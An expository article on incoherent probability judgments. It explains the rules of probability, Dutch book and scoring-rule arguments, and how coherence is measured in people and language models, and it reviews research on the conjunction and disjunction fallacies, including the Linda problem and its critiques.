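# Incoherent probability judgments in people and language models: the conjunction fallacy, subadditivity and the balance of positive and negative terms

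## The rules of probability and how judgments are tested against them

A probability judgment is an estimate of how likely something is, such as rain tomorrow or a patient having a certain disease. Probability theory allows almost any single estimate, but it restricts which estimates a person can consistently hold together. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain cannot consistently think there is a 35% chance of rain and cold together, because every rainy, cold day is a rainy day. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often break such rules, and tend to do so in the same directions. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models' answers break the rules too.

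A set of probability judgments is coherent if the judgments are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. This means that at least one assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes yields every judgment in the set.

### The rules

The rules below all follow from three axioms, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. No probability is negative. A statement that must be true has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

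Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.30, the chance of cold is 0.40, and the chance of both is 0.20. Then the chance of rain without cold is 0.10, and the chance of cold without rain is 0.20. Adding these to the 0.20 for both gives a 0.50 chance of "rain or cold", meaning at least one of the two. The remaining 0.50 is the chance that tomorrow is neither rainy nor cold.

| Rule | In symbols | In the weather example |
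|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | rain 0.30 + no rain 0.70 = 1 |
| Additivity, for events that exclude each other | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | rain with cold 0.20 + rain without cold 0.10 = rain 0.30 |
| Conjunction rule | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and ≤ P(B) | 0.20 is below both 0.30 and 0.40 |
| Disjunction rule | P(A or B) ≥ P(A) and ≥ P(B) | 0.50 is above both 0.30 and 0.40 |
| Addition law | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 | 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 |

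The conjunction rule follows from additivity. The chance of rain is the chance of rain with cold plus the chance of rain without cold, and since the second part cannot be negative, the first cannot exceed the total. In the general version, which philosophers call No Drop, confidence in a claim should not exceed confidence in anything it entails (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). Adding the chance of rain to the chance of cold counts cold, rainy days twice, so the addition law subtracts their chance once to give the chance of "rain or cold".

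Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, write the addition law as it appears in the table, with all the terms on one side and zero on the other. A researcher can then put a person's four estimates into the sum, and any difference from zero gives the size and direction of the error. A signed sum of this kind, which must equal a fixed number for any coherent judge, is called a probabilistic identity.

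Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. Suppose someone judges the probability of rain as 0.30, cold as 0.40, "rain and cold" as 0.35 and "rain or cold" as 0.35. These judgments satisfy the addition law, because the first two and the last two both sum to 0.70. But they break the conjunction rule, because "rain and cold" is judged more likely than rain, and the disjunction rule, because "rain or cold" is judged less likely than cold. The conjunction rule sets only a ceiling and the disjunction rule only a floor, so a person's judgments can satisfy both and still be far from correct.

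Averaging across people can also hide incoherence. If half of a group gives probabilities for rain and no rain that sum to 1.20, and the other half's sum to 0.80, the average sum is exactly 1 although nobody is coherent. Researchers therefore report the absolute error as well as the signed error, because opposite mistakes cancel only in the signed error.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Judgments can be coherent, meaning consistent with each other, without being accurate about the world. A forecaster in the same town might announce 0.90 for rain, 0.80 for cold, 0.75 for both and 0.95 for at least one. These numbers satisfy every rule in the table, but all of them are badly wrong. A neighbour who says 0.31 for rain and 0.70 for no rain is incoherent, because the two sum to 1.01, but would be a much better guide to whether to carry an umbrella.

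Coherent answers can also be uninformative. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested models on questions with exactly three possible labels. They point out that a system that always gave a probability of 1/3 to each label being right and 2/3 to it being wrong would pass all their checks but give no information about the particular case.

Why then should anyone care about coherence? There are two classic arguments, one about money and one about truth.

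### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side however things turn out. Suppose Ann judges the probability of rain to be 0.30 and that of "rain and cold" to be 0.35, and treats these judgments as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event occurs. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on "rain and cold" for 35 cents and buys a ticket on rain from her for 30 cents, which leaves her down 5 cents before the outcome is known.

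| Tomorrow | Ann collects on "rain and cold" | Ann pays out on "rain" | Ann's result, with the 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and cold | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$0.05 |
| Rain without cold | $0 | $1.00 | −$1.05 |
| No rain | $0 | $0 | −$0.05 |

The bookmaker can do this knowing only Ann's prices and nothing about the weather. Similarly, if someone prices a whole below the sum of its parts, the bookmaker can sell them the parts and buy the whole from them. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a companion theorem that no such set of bets exists against prices that obey the axioms.

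The argument assumes that a degree of belief is a price at which its holder would either buy or sell a bet, that the value of money is strictly proportional to its amount, and that bets that are fair individually remain fair in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the last assumption: a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus may happily accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Ann can also decline to bet. A more serious problem is that the bookmaker could take the opposite side of each bet, which would guarantee Ann a profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this symmetry to build a parody "Czech Book" argument for incoherence.

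So the lost 5 cents cannot be the only objection to Ann's prices. A reading that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who first sketched the argument in the 1920s, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Someone who values a bet on rain at 30 cents, but values the same bet at 35 cents when it is split into two tickets (rain with cold, rain without cold), is letting the price depend on how the bet is described. This reading seems more persuasive, though it still assumes that beliefs guide choices in a fairly straightforward way.

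A Dutch book can be used to measure incoherence, whether or not it succeeds as a philosophical argument. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the incoherence of a set of judgments as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stake. In Ann's case, the two $1 tickets guarantee 5 cents, or 2.5 cents per dollar. Andrews and Sarkar also prove that this number equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single judgment. Ann could make her pair coherent by moving both judgments to 0.325, a change of 0.025 each. This measure can be computed without knowing the outcomes, so it can be used to test judgments about events that have not happened yet.

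### The accuracy argument

The second argument leaves out betting altogether. Score each judgment by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and add up the scores. Lower is better. Ann's pair (0.30 for rain, 0.35 for "rain and cold") gets the following penalties next to the repaired pair (0.325 for both):

| Tomorrow | Ann's penalty | Penalty of the repaired pair |
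|---|---|---|
| Rain and cold | 0.9125 | 0.9113 |
| Rain without cold | 0.6125 | 0.5613 |
| No rain | 0.2125 | 0.2113 |

The repaired pair has the lower penalty in every row. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no set has a lower penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. The result holds for every "proper" scoring rule, which is roughly a continuous rule under which people expect the lowest penalty only if they report what they believe. The squared penalty is proper, but the plain difference is not, because someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.48 from reporting 0.60 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65.

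The theorem guarantees only that some coherent set scores better than Ann's. Many coherent sets score far worse, including that of the forecaster who announced 0.90 for rain. Different scoring rules may also favour different replacements for the same incoherent set, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses.

Earlier studies gave little sign that coherent people judge more accurately. Medical expertise improved doctors' accuracy without improving their coherence, and among professional economists the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, ran a larger test with 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. The participants estimated how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals, and answered matching questions about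 coloured balls in an urn. Each group of three questions covered all the possibilities once, so the estimates should have summed to 1,000. Perfectly accurate answers are automatically coherent, so noise in a single set of answers could create a correlation on its own. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured coherence on one group of questions and accuracy on another. This gave 30 correlations for each level of expertise, of which 25 were significantly positive among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among experts. None was significantly negative.

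Coherence and accuracy are similarly linked in language models. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns, the rankings by coherence and accuracy agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), although the models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence and only slightly in accuracy.

### Asking people

A researcher can ask people to rank several events from most to least likely, to choose the likelier of two, or to give each a numerical probability. Rankings and choices are easy for people to make, and they are enough to test the conjunction and disjunction rules, which only limit which of two judgments can be higher. The Linda problem, the best-known question in the field, uses such a comparison. Rankings and choices cannot test additivity or the addition law, which require numbers.

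Rounding can make numerical estimates incoherent. If someone gives three estimates of one third as 0.30 each, they sum to 0.90 instead of 1. Earlier work had also found that people estimate better when they give frequencies than when they use a scale from zero to one, so Zhu and colleagues asked for frequencies out of 1,000. They allowed only 60 seconds per question to discourage people from calculating the answer or looking it up.

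In a within-subjects design, the same person judges rain, cold, and "rain and cold". This can show that an individual's judgments are incoherent, but it lets respondents notice how the questions are related and adjust their answers. In a between-subjects design, one group judges rain, another judges "rain and cold", and the researcher compares the averages. This hides the relation, but any incoherence is in the group averages rather than in one person's answers. The addition law can still be applied to those averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. However, the averages don't show how many people would break a rule if they answered every question. A common compromise is to give each person all the questions, scattered among others.

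### Asking language models

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Researchers can therefore measure its judgment in two ways. They can ask for a number and read what the model writes, which is the verbalised probability. Or they can ask a yes/no question, such as "Will it rain tomorrow?", and measure how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes", which is the token probability. Li and colleagues calculated the token probability by separately adding up the probabilities of the tokens that spell "yes" and those that spell "no", then rescaling the two totals so that they summed to 1.

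Token probabilities may not be a more direct measure of what a model believes than the probabilities it verbalises. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of statements of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X". On average, its token probabilities for the two statements summed to 0.264 less than 1, while its verbalised probabilities summed to 0.054 more than 1. The verbalised probabilities were also coarse, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of them.

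Token probabilities also shift with the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given to factual questions and measured the probability each model assigned to the tokens of its own answer after different prompts. The same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. A related method measures the probability of a whole sentence, such as "It will rain tomorrow". This is an even worse guide to what the model would judge true because, as *If Probable, Then Acceptable* (2025) explains, it reflects the wording of the sentence rather than its meaning.

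Verbalised answers can vary from one call to the next. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero, the model takes the most likely token each time, while at one it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar set the temperature to one where they could, but the services they used to access the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept the setting.

The usual remedy for noise is to repeat each call and average the answers, or at least measure their spread. But averaging repeated calls to a model is a poor substitute for averaging across people. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical on all five passes, so averaging removed little of its incoherence. Repetition is more useful for estimating how much incoherence noise alone would produce, as Li and colleagues did for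 Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. A coherent system with Jev's variation between calls would have missed complementarity by about 0.013 on average, whereas Jev missed it by 0.064.

Researchers face a similar choice of design when they test language models. In separate elicitation, they ask each question in a new session. In joint elicitation, the model answers several related questions in one response, which can change how coherent its answers are. Separate elicitation resembles a between-subjects design because the model cannot compare its answers. However, the same model gives all of them, so differences between respondents cannot explain any incoherence.

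## The conjunction and disjunction fallacies in people

### Early work on compound events

Before psychologists looked for violations of the conjunction rule, they studied how well people combine chances. A journey with several changes goes to plan only if the traveller chooses correctly at every stage. If the stages are independent, the chance of this is found by multiplying the chances for each stage. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971) simulated such situations in an experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*. They note that earlier experiments had suggested that many people add the chances instead of multiplying them. With a one-in-four chance at each of two stages, adding gives one half, but the correct answer is one in sixteen.

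Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles such as these, which have almost the same chance of winning:

| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |
| A red marble in a single draw from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
| A red marble in every one of seven draws from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |

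Most people preferred the gamble on seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the gamble on at least one red, so they picked the worse gamble both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of the probability of a compound event stay too close to the probability of its components. Someone who starts from 0.90 and lowers it too little will overestimate the chance of seven reds in a row, and someone who starts from 0.10 and raises it too little will underestimate the chance of at least one. The same habit would make a plan with many necessary steps look too promising, and a machine that fails if any one of its many parts fails look too safe.

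An estimate of 0.60 for seven reds in a row would be too high, but it would not break the conjunction rule because it is below the 0.90 probability of red on each draw. However, Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found that fewer than half of the participants consistently followed the rule by keeping the probability of a conjunction at or below that of its least likely component. Even those who did overestimated the smallest probabilities. This overestimation may have no single cause. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimation.

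### The Linda problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known violations in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. In the most famous problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Three of the statements were that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. The other five were fillers, for example that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes.

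The description fits a feminist well and a bank teller badly. Among 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller". The figure was 90% among 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% among 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. Random ranking would produce this order half the time.

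Tversky and Kahneman also ran the problem as a between-subjects test, in which each list contained either the conjunction or its two components, never both. The undergraduates made the same error in both versions, giving the conjunction an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4. Tversky and Kahneman had expected errors in the between-subjects test, because nothing prompts the comparison, but they had thought that people who saw all three statements would notice that one included another and correct themselves.

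Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people obey the rule. They dropped the fillers and put the two critical statements side by side:

| Task | Participants | Share favouring "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
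| Choose the more convincing of two arguments | 58 undergraduates | 65% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller" expanded to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a hypothetical $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

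In the argument task, people saw a good argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and a bad one, that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most people found the bad argument more convincing.

The rates in the table should be compared with different baselines. The 56% who bet on the conjunction are barely more than the 50% expected from random choice, so this result shows that many people missed the better bet, but is little evidence that they preferred the worse one. The 57% in the "whether or not" version is stronger evidence, because a rating scale allows ties and only 16% of these participants gave the conjunction the lower rating.

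The graduate students' 36% shows that training can help. But the doctoral students had done no better than anyone else when fillers separated the critical statements, so training seems to help people apply the rule once they see that it is relevant, without changing their impression of Linda. In later interviews, untrained participants had generally noticed that one statement included the other, but had not seen why this should determine which was more probable. One who accepted the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

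### Words, doctors and forecasters

People also make the error without a personality sketch like Linda's. Tversky and Kahneman asked 52 people to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in four pages of a novel, or about 2,000 words. The median estimate was 13.4. Another 53 people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily. Students who had a minute to list examples produced an average of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" and 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

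These estimates are far from coherent. Raising the lower estimate threefold would remove the contradiction, but it would also imply that there are no words like "present" or "content", which have "n" in sixth place but don't end in "-ing". If people believe that half of the words with "n" in sixth place end in "-ing", they would need to raise the estimate sixfold.

Physicians also commit the conjunction fallacy when judging medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions and lists of symptoms to rank by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath. The list included partial paralysis, a very untypical symptom, both alone and combined with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination as more likely than the untypical symptom alone, and at least 73%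 did so in every problem. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

The forecasters were 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. Forecasters also gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a higher probability when it was paired with a dramatic price rise (0.36%) than when no price rise was mentioned (0.22%). Each forecaster saw only one version,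 so these results concern group averages. Still, a client who asks about a detailed scenario may get a higher estimate than one who asks only about its outcome.

### Why added detail can make an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman explain the conjunction fallacy mainly by representativeness, which is how well an outcome matches a model of the person or process that would produce it. When people read about Linda, they immediately sense how well she fits each statement, and this feeling shapes their estimate of its probability. Adding a fitting detail to an ill-fitting statement improves the match but cannot make the statement more probable.

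Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 other students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Of these students, 85% ranked feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. Average ranks for resemblance and probability followed almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. When they left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

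People can distinguish representativeness from frequency when a question requires it. In one group of Stanford students, 68% said it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh over 135. In another group, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. People therefore probably get the Linda problem wrong because the description gives them a strong impression of fit that they don't check, rather than because they lack a concept of frequency.

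Some problems contain no description to match. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates that a health survey had included a Mr F., chosen at random, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to the link between age and heart attacks. Another version removed the link without changing the probability of either component, by pairing Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G. The error rate among 90 people fell to 29%.

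The account therefore covers impressions of similarity, ease of recall and causal strength. This breadth is also a weakness, because it is hard to predict which impression will dominate or how large the error will be. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of this research, has objected that the heuristics are vague. In the commentary *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins defends the original findings but agrees that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses that need examination.

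#### Averaging

A more exact proposal is that people average the two probabilities when they should multiply them. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, write the rule as

P(A and B) = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B),

where A is the less likely event and β is a weight between 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.05 chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 0.80 chance that she is a feminist. With β at 0.80, the value that Nilsson and colleagues used, the estimate for both is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.20. This is four times the estimate for bank teller. Multiplying would give 0.04 if the two were independent.

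Nilsson and colleagues tested the conjunction rule on material with no stereotypes or causal links. In their study, 29 students in Basel watched 40 draws from each of five boxes of solid and striped marbles. The students then estimated the chance of single draws and of pairs, such as a solid marble from the black box and a striped one from the green. They overestimated the chance of the pairs by 0.18 on average, and about half of their pair estimates broke the rule.

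After another round of draws, their estimates for pairs followed the true probabilities more closely (the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.62), but the estimates were still too high by 0.17 and participants made just as many conjunction errors. This would be expected if experience improved the numbers people put into the formula but the formula stayed wrong. Most participants' estimates fitted averaging better than multiplication. In a further experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the single probabilities. The aids reduced the overestimation and made multiplication fit better, which suggests that some people average because multiplying from memory is too demanding.

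Averaging cannot be the whole explanation. An average always lies between the two numbers, so it can produce single fallacies but never double ones, which are common in some problems. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 Stanford students about Peter, a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. They asked the students to rank how likely he was to run the second half-mile in under 1:55, to run the whole mile in under 4:00, and to do both. Of these students, 76% ranked the conjunction above at least one component and 48% ranked it above both. Averaging also doesn't explain why the fallacy rate fell from 58% to 29% when the researchers moved the advanced age from Mr F. to Mr G.

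#### Confirmation

Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed in 2013 that the fallacy depends on confirmation, meaning how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. This can differ greatly from how probable the detail is. Suppose that, before reading the description, someone gives Linda a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 0.2% chance of being a feminist bank teller. The description might lower the first probability to 1% and raise the second to 0.6%. Feminist bank teller is still less probable, but its probability has tripled while that of bank teller has halved. Someone who responds to this change instead of the resulting probability will wrongly rank feminist bank teller as more probable.

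We cannot tell from the Linda problem whether the added detail's probability or its support from the description matters, because the detail is both probable and well supported. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated the two with a person who has a degree in violin performance. Participants considered whether this person was an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, but a violin degree is no evidence of owning one. The degree is good evidence of giving music lessons, though this is less common than owning an umbrella. If people averaged the probabilities, they should have made more errors with the umbrella, but they made most of their errors with the music lessons.

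This result is strong evidence against an account based only on the components' probabilities. It is weaker evidence against representativeness, since music lessons also match our picture of a violinist. Tversky and Kahneman had noted that a trait can be representative of a group because it is much more common in that group than elsewhere, and confirmation can be seen as a more exact version of that idea. Confirmation also fits the heart-attack problem, in which having had a heart attack is evidence of being over 55. It fits the boxes of marbles less well, because half of the estimates for pairs broke the rule even though a draw from one box gives no evidence about a draw from another. Different processes may well produce the fallacy in different problems, as Beyth-Marom concluded about overestimation.

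### The disjunction fallacy

Bar-Hillel's gambles suggested that people judge "A or B" too unlikely, just as they judge "A and B" too likely, but earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people rate a disjunction below one of its components. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, asked about unrelated events in the news. One pair was American car companies raising their average prices by at least $25 and the Detroit Tigers finishing with a better record than the Cleveland Indians. The participants, law-office clients and people at the University of Michigan, ranked the two events, their conjunction and their disjunction by likelihood.

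For each pair of events, more than half of the participants ranked the disjunction below at least one component. With the two likely events above, 32% ranked it below one component and 38% below both. When the researchers reversed both events to make them unlikely, the figures were 45% and 10%.

Forced rankings inflate these rates. Someone who ranked A, B and "A or B" at random would put the disjunction first a third of the time, second (a single fallacy) a third of the time, and last (a double fallacy) a third of the time. The 32% and 38% for the likely pair are close to this, so on their own they show that people fail to apply the rule that would always put the disjunction first, but not that people are systematically biased against disjunctions.

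Carlson and Yates's follow-up study, with 174 students at Ohio University, gives stronger evidence. The students committed a disjunction fallacy more than 80% of the time, well above the two thirds that random ranking would produce. Most of the errors were single ones, in which students ranked the disjunction below one event but not the other. For example, in a problem about a peace treaty between Syria and Israel and a television show's ratings, when students considered one event likely and the other unlikely, 78% ranked the disjunction between the two events and only 11% ranked it below both.

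Averaging would produce this pattern, and Carlson and Yates proposed that people do average in such cases, perhaps because "or" suggests a compromise. For conjunctions, they proposed that people instead give each event a positive value if it seems likely and a negative one if it seems unlikely, then add the values. If A is +2 and B is −1, "A and B" is +1, which lies between them and gives a single fallacy. If both values are positive, the sum is higher than either and gives a double fallacy, as with Peter's race. If both are negative, the sum is lower than either and there is no fallacy.

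Carlson and Yates's averaging rule for disjunctions allows double fallacies, in which people rank the disjunction below both events, only when the two events seem equally likely and people must order them at random. Yet in a problem about the actress Bo Derek and Soviet troops in Afghanistan, 34% of the students who thought one event likely and the other unlikely still ranked the disjunction below both. Carlson and Yates accept that the model does not explain all the data. People have since made double disjunction fallacies in judgments about American politics, according to the review of human evidence in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026).

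A disjunction need not contain the word "or". In 1993 Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter described people and asked how likely each was to belong to various categories, some of which contained others. A student whose description suited literature might seem more likely to study literature than the humanities, although the humanities include literature and other subjects. Representativeness offers a simple explanation, because the narrow category fits the student better than the broad one.

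### Did people understand the question?

Many critics doubt that these answers are errors in reasoning about probability. Ordinary language often means more or less than its logical translation, so participants may be correctly answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

#### "And", "or" and "bank teller"

"And" sometimes combines two groups instead of picking out their overlap. A sign that welcomes dogs and cats, for example, welcomes animals of either kind. If "bank tellers and feminists" means everyone in either group, people are right to judge it larger than the group of bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist who has often worked with Gigerenzer, argued that this reading explains many of the reported effects. The reading seems strained for "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", which is about one person.

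Tversky and Kahneman tested people's understanding of "and" with a tennis problem. In October 1980, they asked 93 people to suppose that the champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The researchers then showed 56 other people possible sequences of sets won and lost, and asked which were consistent with each statement. Almost all of them interpreted the statements logically. They counted matches in which Borg lost both the first set and the match as cases of losing the first set, and they required both parts of the combined statement to be true.

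Carlson and Yates checked for a similar ambiguity in "or", which can mean "one or the other but not both". Under that reading, a low estimate for the disjunction doesn't break any rule of probability. They gave some students the wording "A or B, or both" and found no reliable difference in the pattern of errors.

The most natural objection is that people may read "bank teller", when it appears alongside "feminist bank teller", as meaning a bank teller who is not a feminist. It would be coherent to consider that less likely than a feminist bank teller. The wording "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" was meant to rule out this reading, and it reduced the rate of the fallacy on the rating scale from 82% to 57%. The reading may not account for all of that 25-point drop, because the new wording also mentions feminism, which made the statement itself seem more probable.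 When separate groups rated one version each, the average was 3.3 for "bank teller" and 3.9 for the "whether or not" version.

Other evidence suggests that the implication explains only a small part of the effect. In the between-subjects test, people who rated "bank teller" never saw the conjunction, so the implication should not arise, yet the ranks were the same. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 physicians directly, and 60 said they had taken a symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one.

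In 2004, Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson stated the missing alternative explicitly. They asked people whether a randomly chosen Scandinavian was most likely to have blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. Including the third option leaves little reason to read "blond hair" as excluding blue eyes. Many people still chose blond hair and blue eyes.

#### "Probable"

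Gigerenzer and Hertwig also point out that "probable" can mean plausible or supported by evidence. A feminist bank teller is the more plausible character in a story about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman considered a related possibility, that people choose the statement that would be most informative if true. A speaker who is unsure what Linda does now might reasonably prefer a more informative statement that is slightly less likely to be true.

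Tversky and Kahneman tested the conjunction fallacy with a bet, which avoids the word "probable". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students which sequence they would bet on to appear somewhere in 20 rolls, for a prize of $25. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence has a 0.82% chance of appearing at any given point in the rolls, and the longer one 0.55%, but the extra green makes the longer one look more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined the prize.

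Misunderstanding the word cannot explain that result. Only a few participants seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other, which probably could explain it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 88 students arguments for each choice, 76% accepted that the shorter sequence must be the better bet. A similar argument had failed with most people in the Linda problem. In 2002 Ashley Sides, Osherson, Bonini and Riccardo Viale also used real-money bets and again found that people preferred conjunctions to their components.

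#### Frequencies

The largest reductions came from asking people to count. Tversky and Kahneman used a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage had had one or more heart attacks, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one or more. They then changed the questions slightly for other groups of undergraduates:

| Version | Participants | Gave the conjunction a higher number |
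|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

In 1988 Klaus Fiedler applied the idea to Linda by asking participants to imagine 100 people who fit her description and say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The share of participants who committed the fallacy fell from about nine in ten to about one in five. Gigerenzer took such results to suggest that people handle frequencies well and that researchers had been asking about single events in a form people handle badly. Tversky and Kahneman, who had first reported the effect of asking for frequencies, offered a narrower explanation, that thinking about 100 individual men makes it easy to see that the men who are over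 55 and have had heart attacks are a subset of the men who have had heart attacks.

The two explanations predict different results when people estimate frequencies but cannot compare the groups. In the test with "-ing" words, each person estimated the number of words of one kind on a printed page, with no mention of probability, and the estimates were still higher for the smaller group. This favours Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, although the test involved ease of recall and not resemblance to a stereotype.

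Hertwig and Kahneman addressed the disagreement in a joint project in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They agreed beforehand on experiments to test whether frequency questions remove the effect and whether the remaining effect comes from the ambiguity of "and". Conjunction effects appeared in some of the frequency conditions, but the two sides still interpreted the results differently.

Chandrashekar, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, repeated this work in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. Separate groups estimated frequencies for the likely component, the unlikely component, or a conjunction worded with "and" or with "and are", which is harder to read as combining two groups. The effect appeared for Linda, which shows that it holds in a large, recent study, and the researchers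 found no evidence that ambiguity caused it. There was no effect for James, another character from the 2001 project, so a sketch and a list of occupations do not always produce a conjunction fallacy.

#### Experience, incentives and discussion

Another criticism is that researchers have chosen tasks that make people look incompetent. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) analysed 604 experiments on judgment, including work on compound events. Researchers in the 1960s often let participants learn probabilities through repeated experience, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. After 1974, most experiments presented written scenarios, and the conclusions became much more negative. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they built their problems to elicit errors and that the rates do not estimate how common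 such errors are in general. But errors also persist when people learn from experience. Nilsson and colleagues' students watched 80 draws from every box and could earn a bonus for accuracy, and half of their estimates for pairs still broke the rule.

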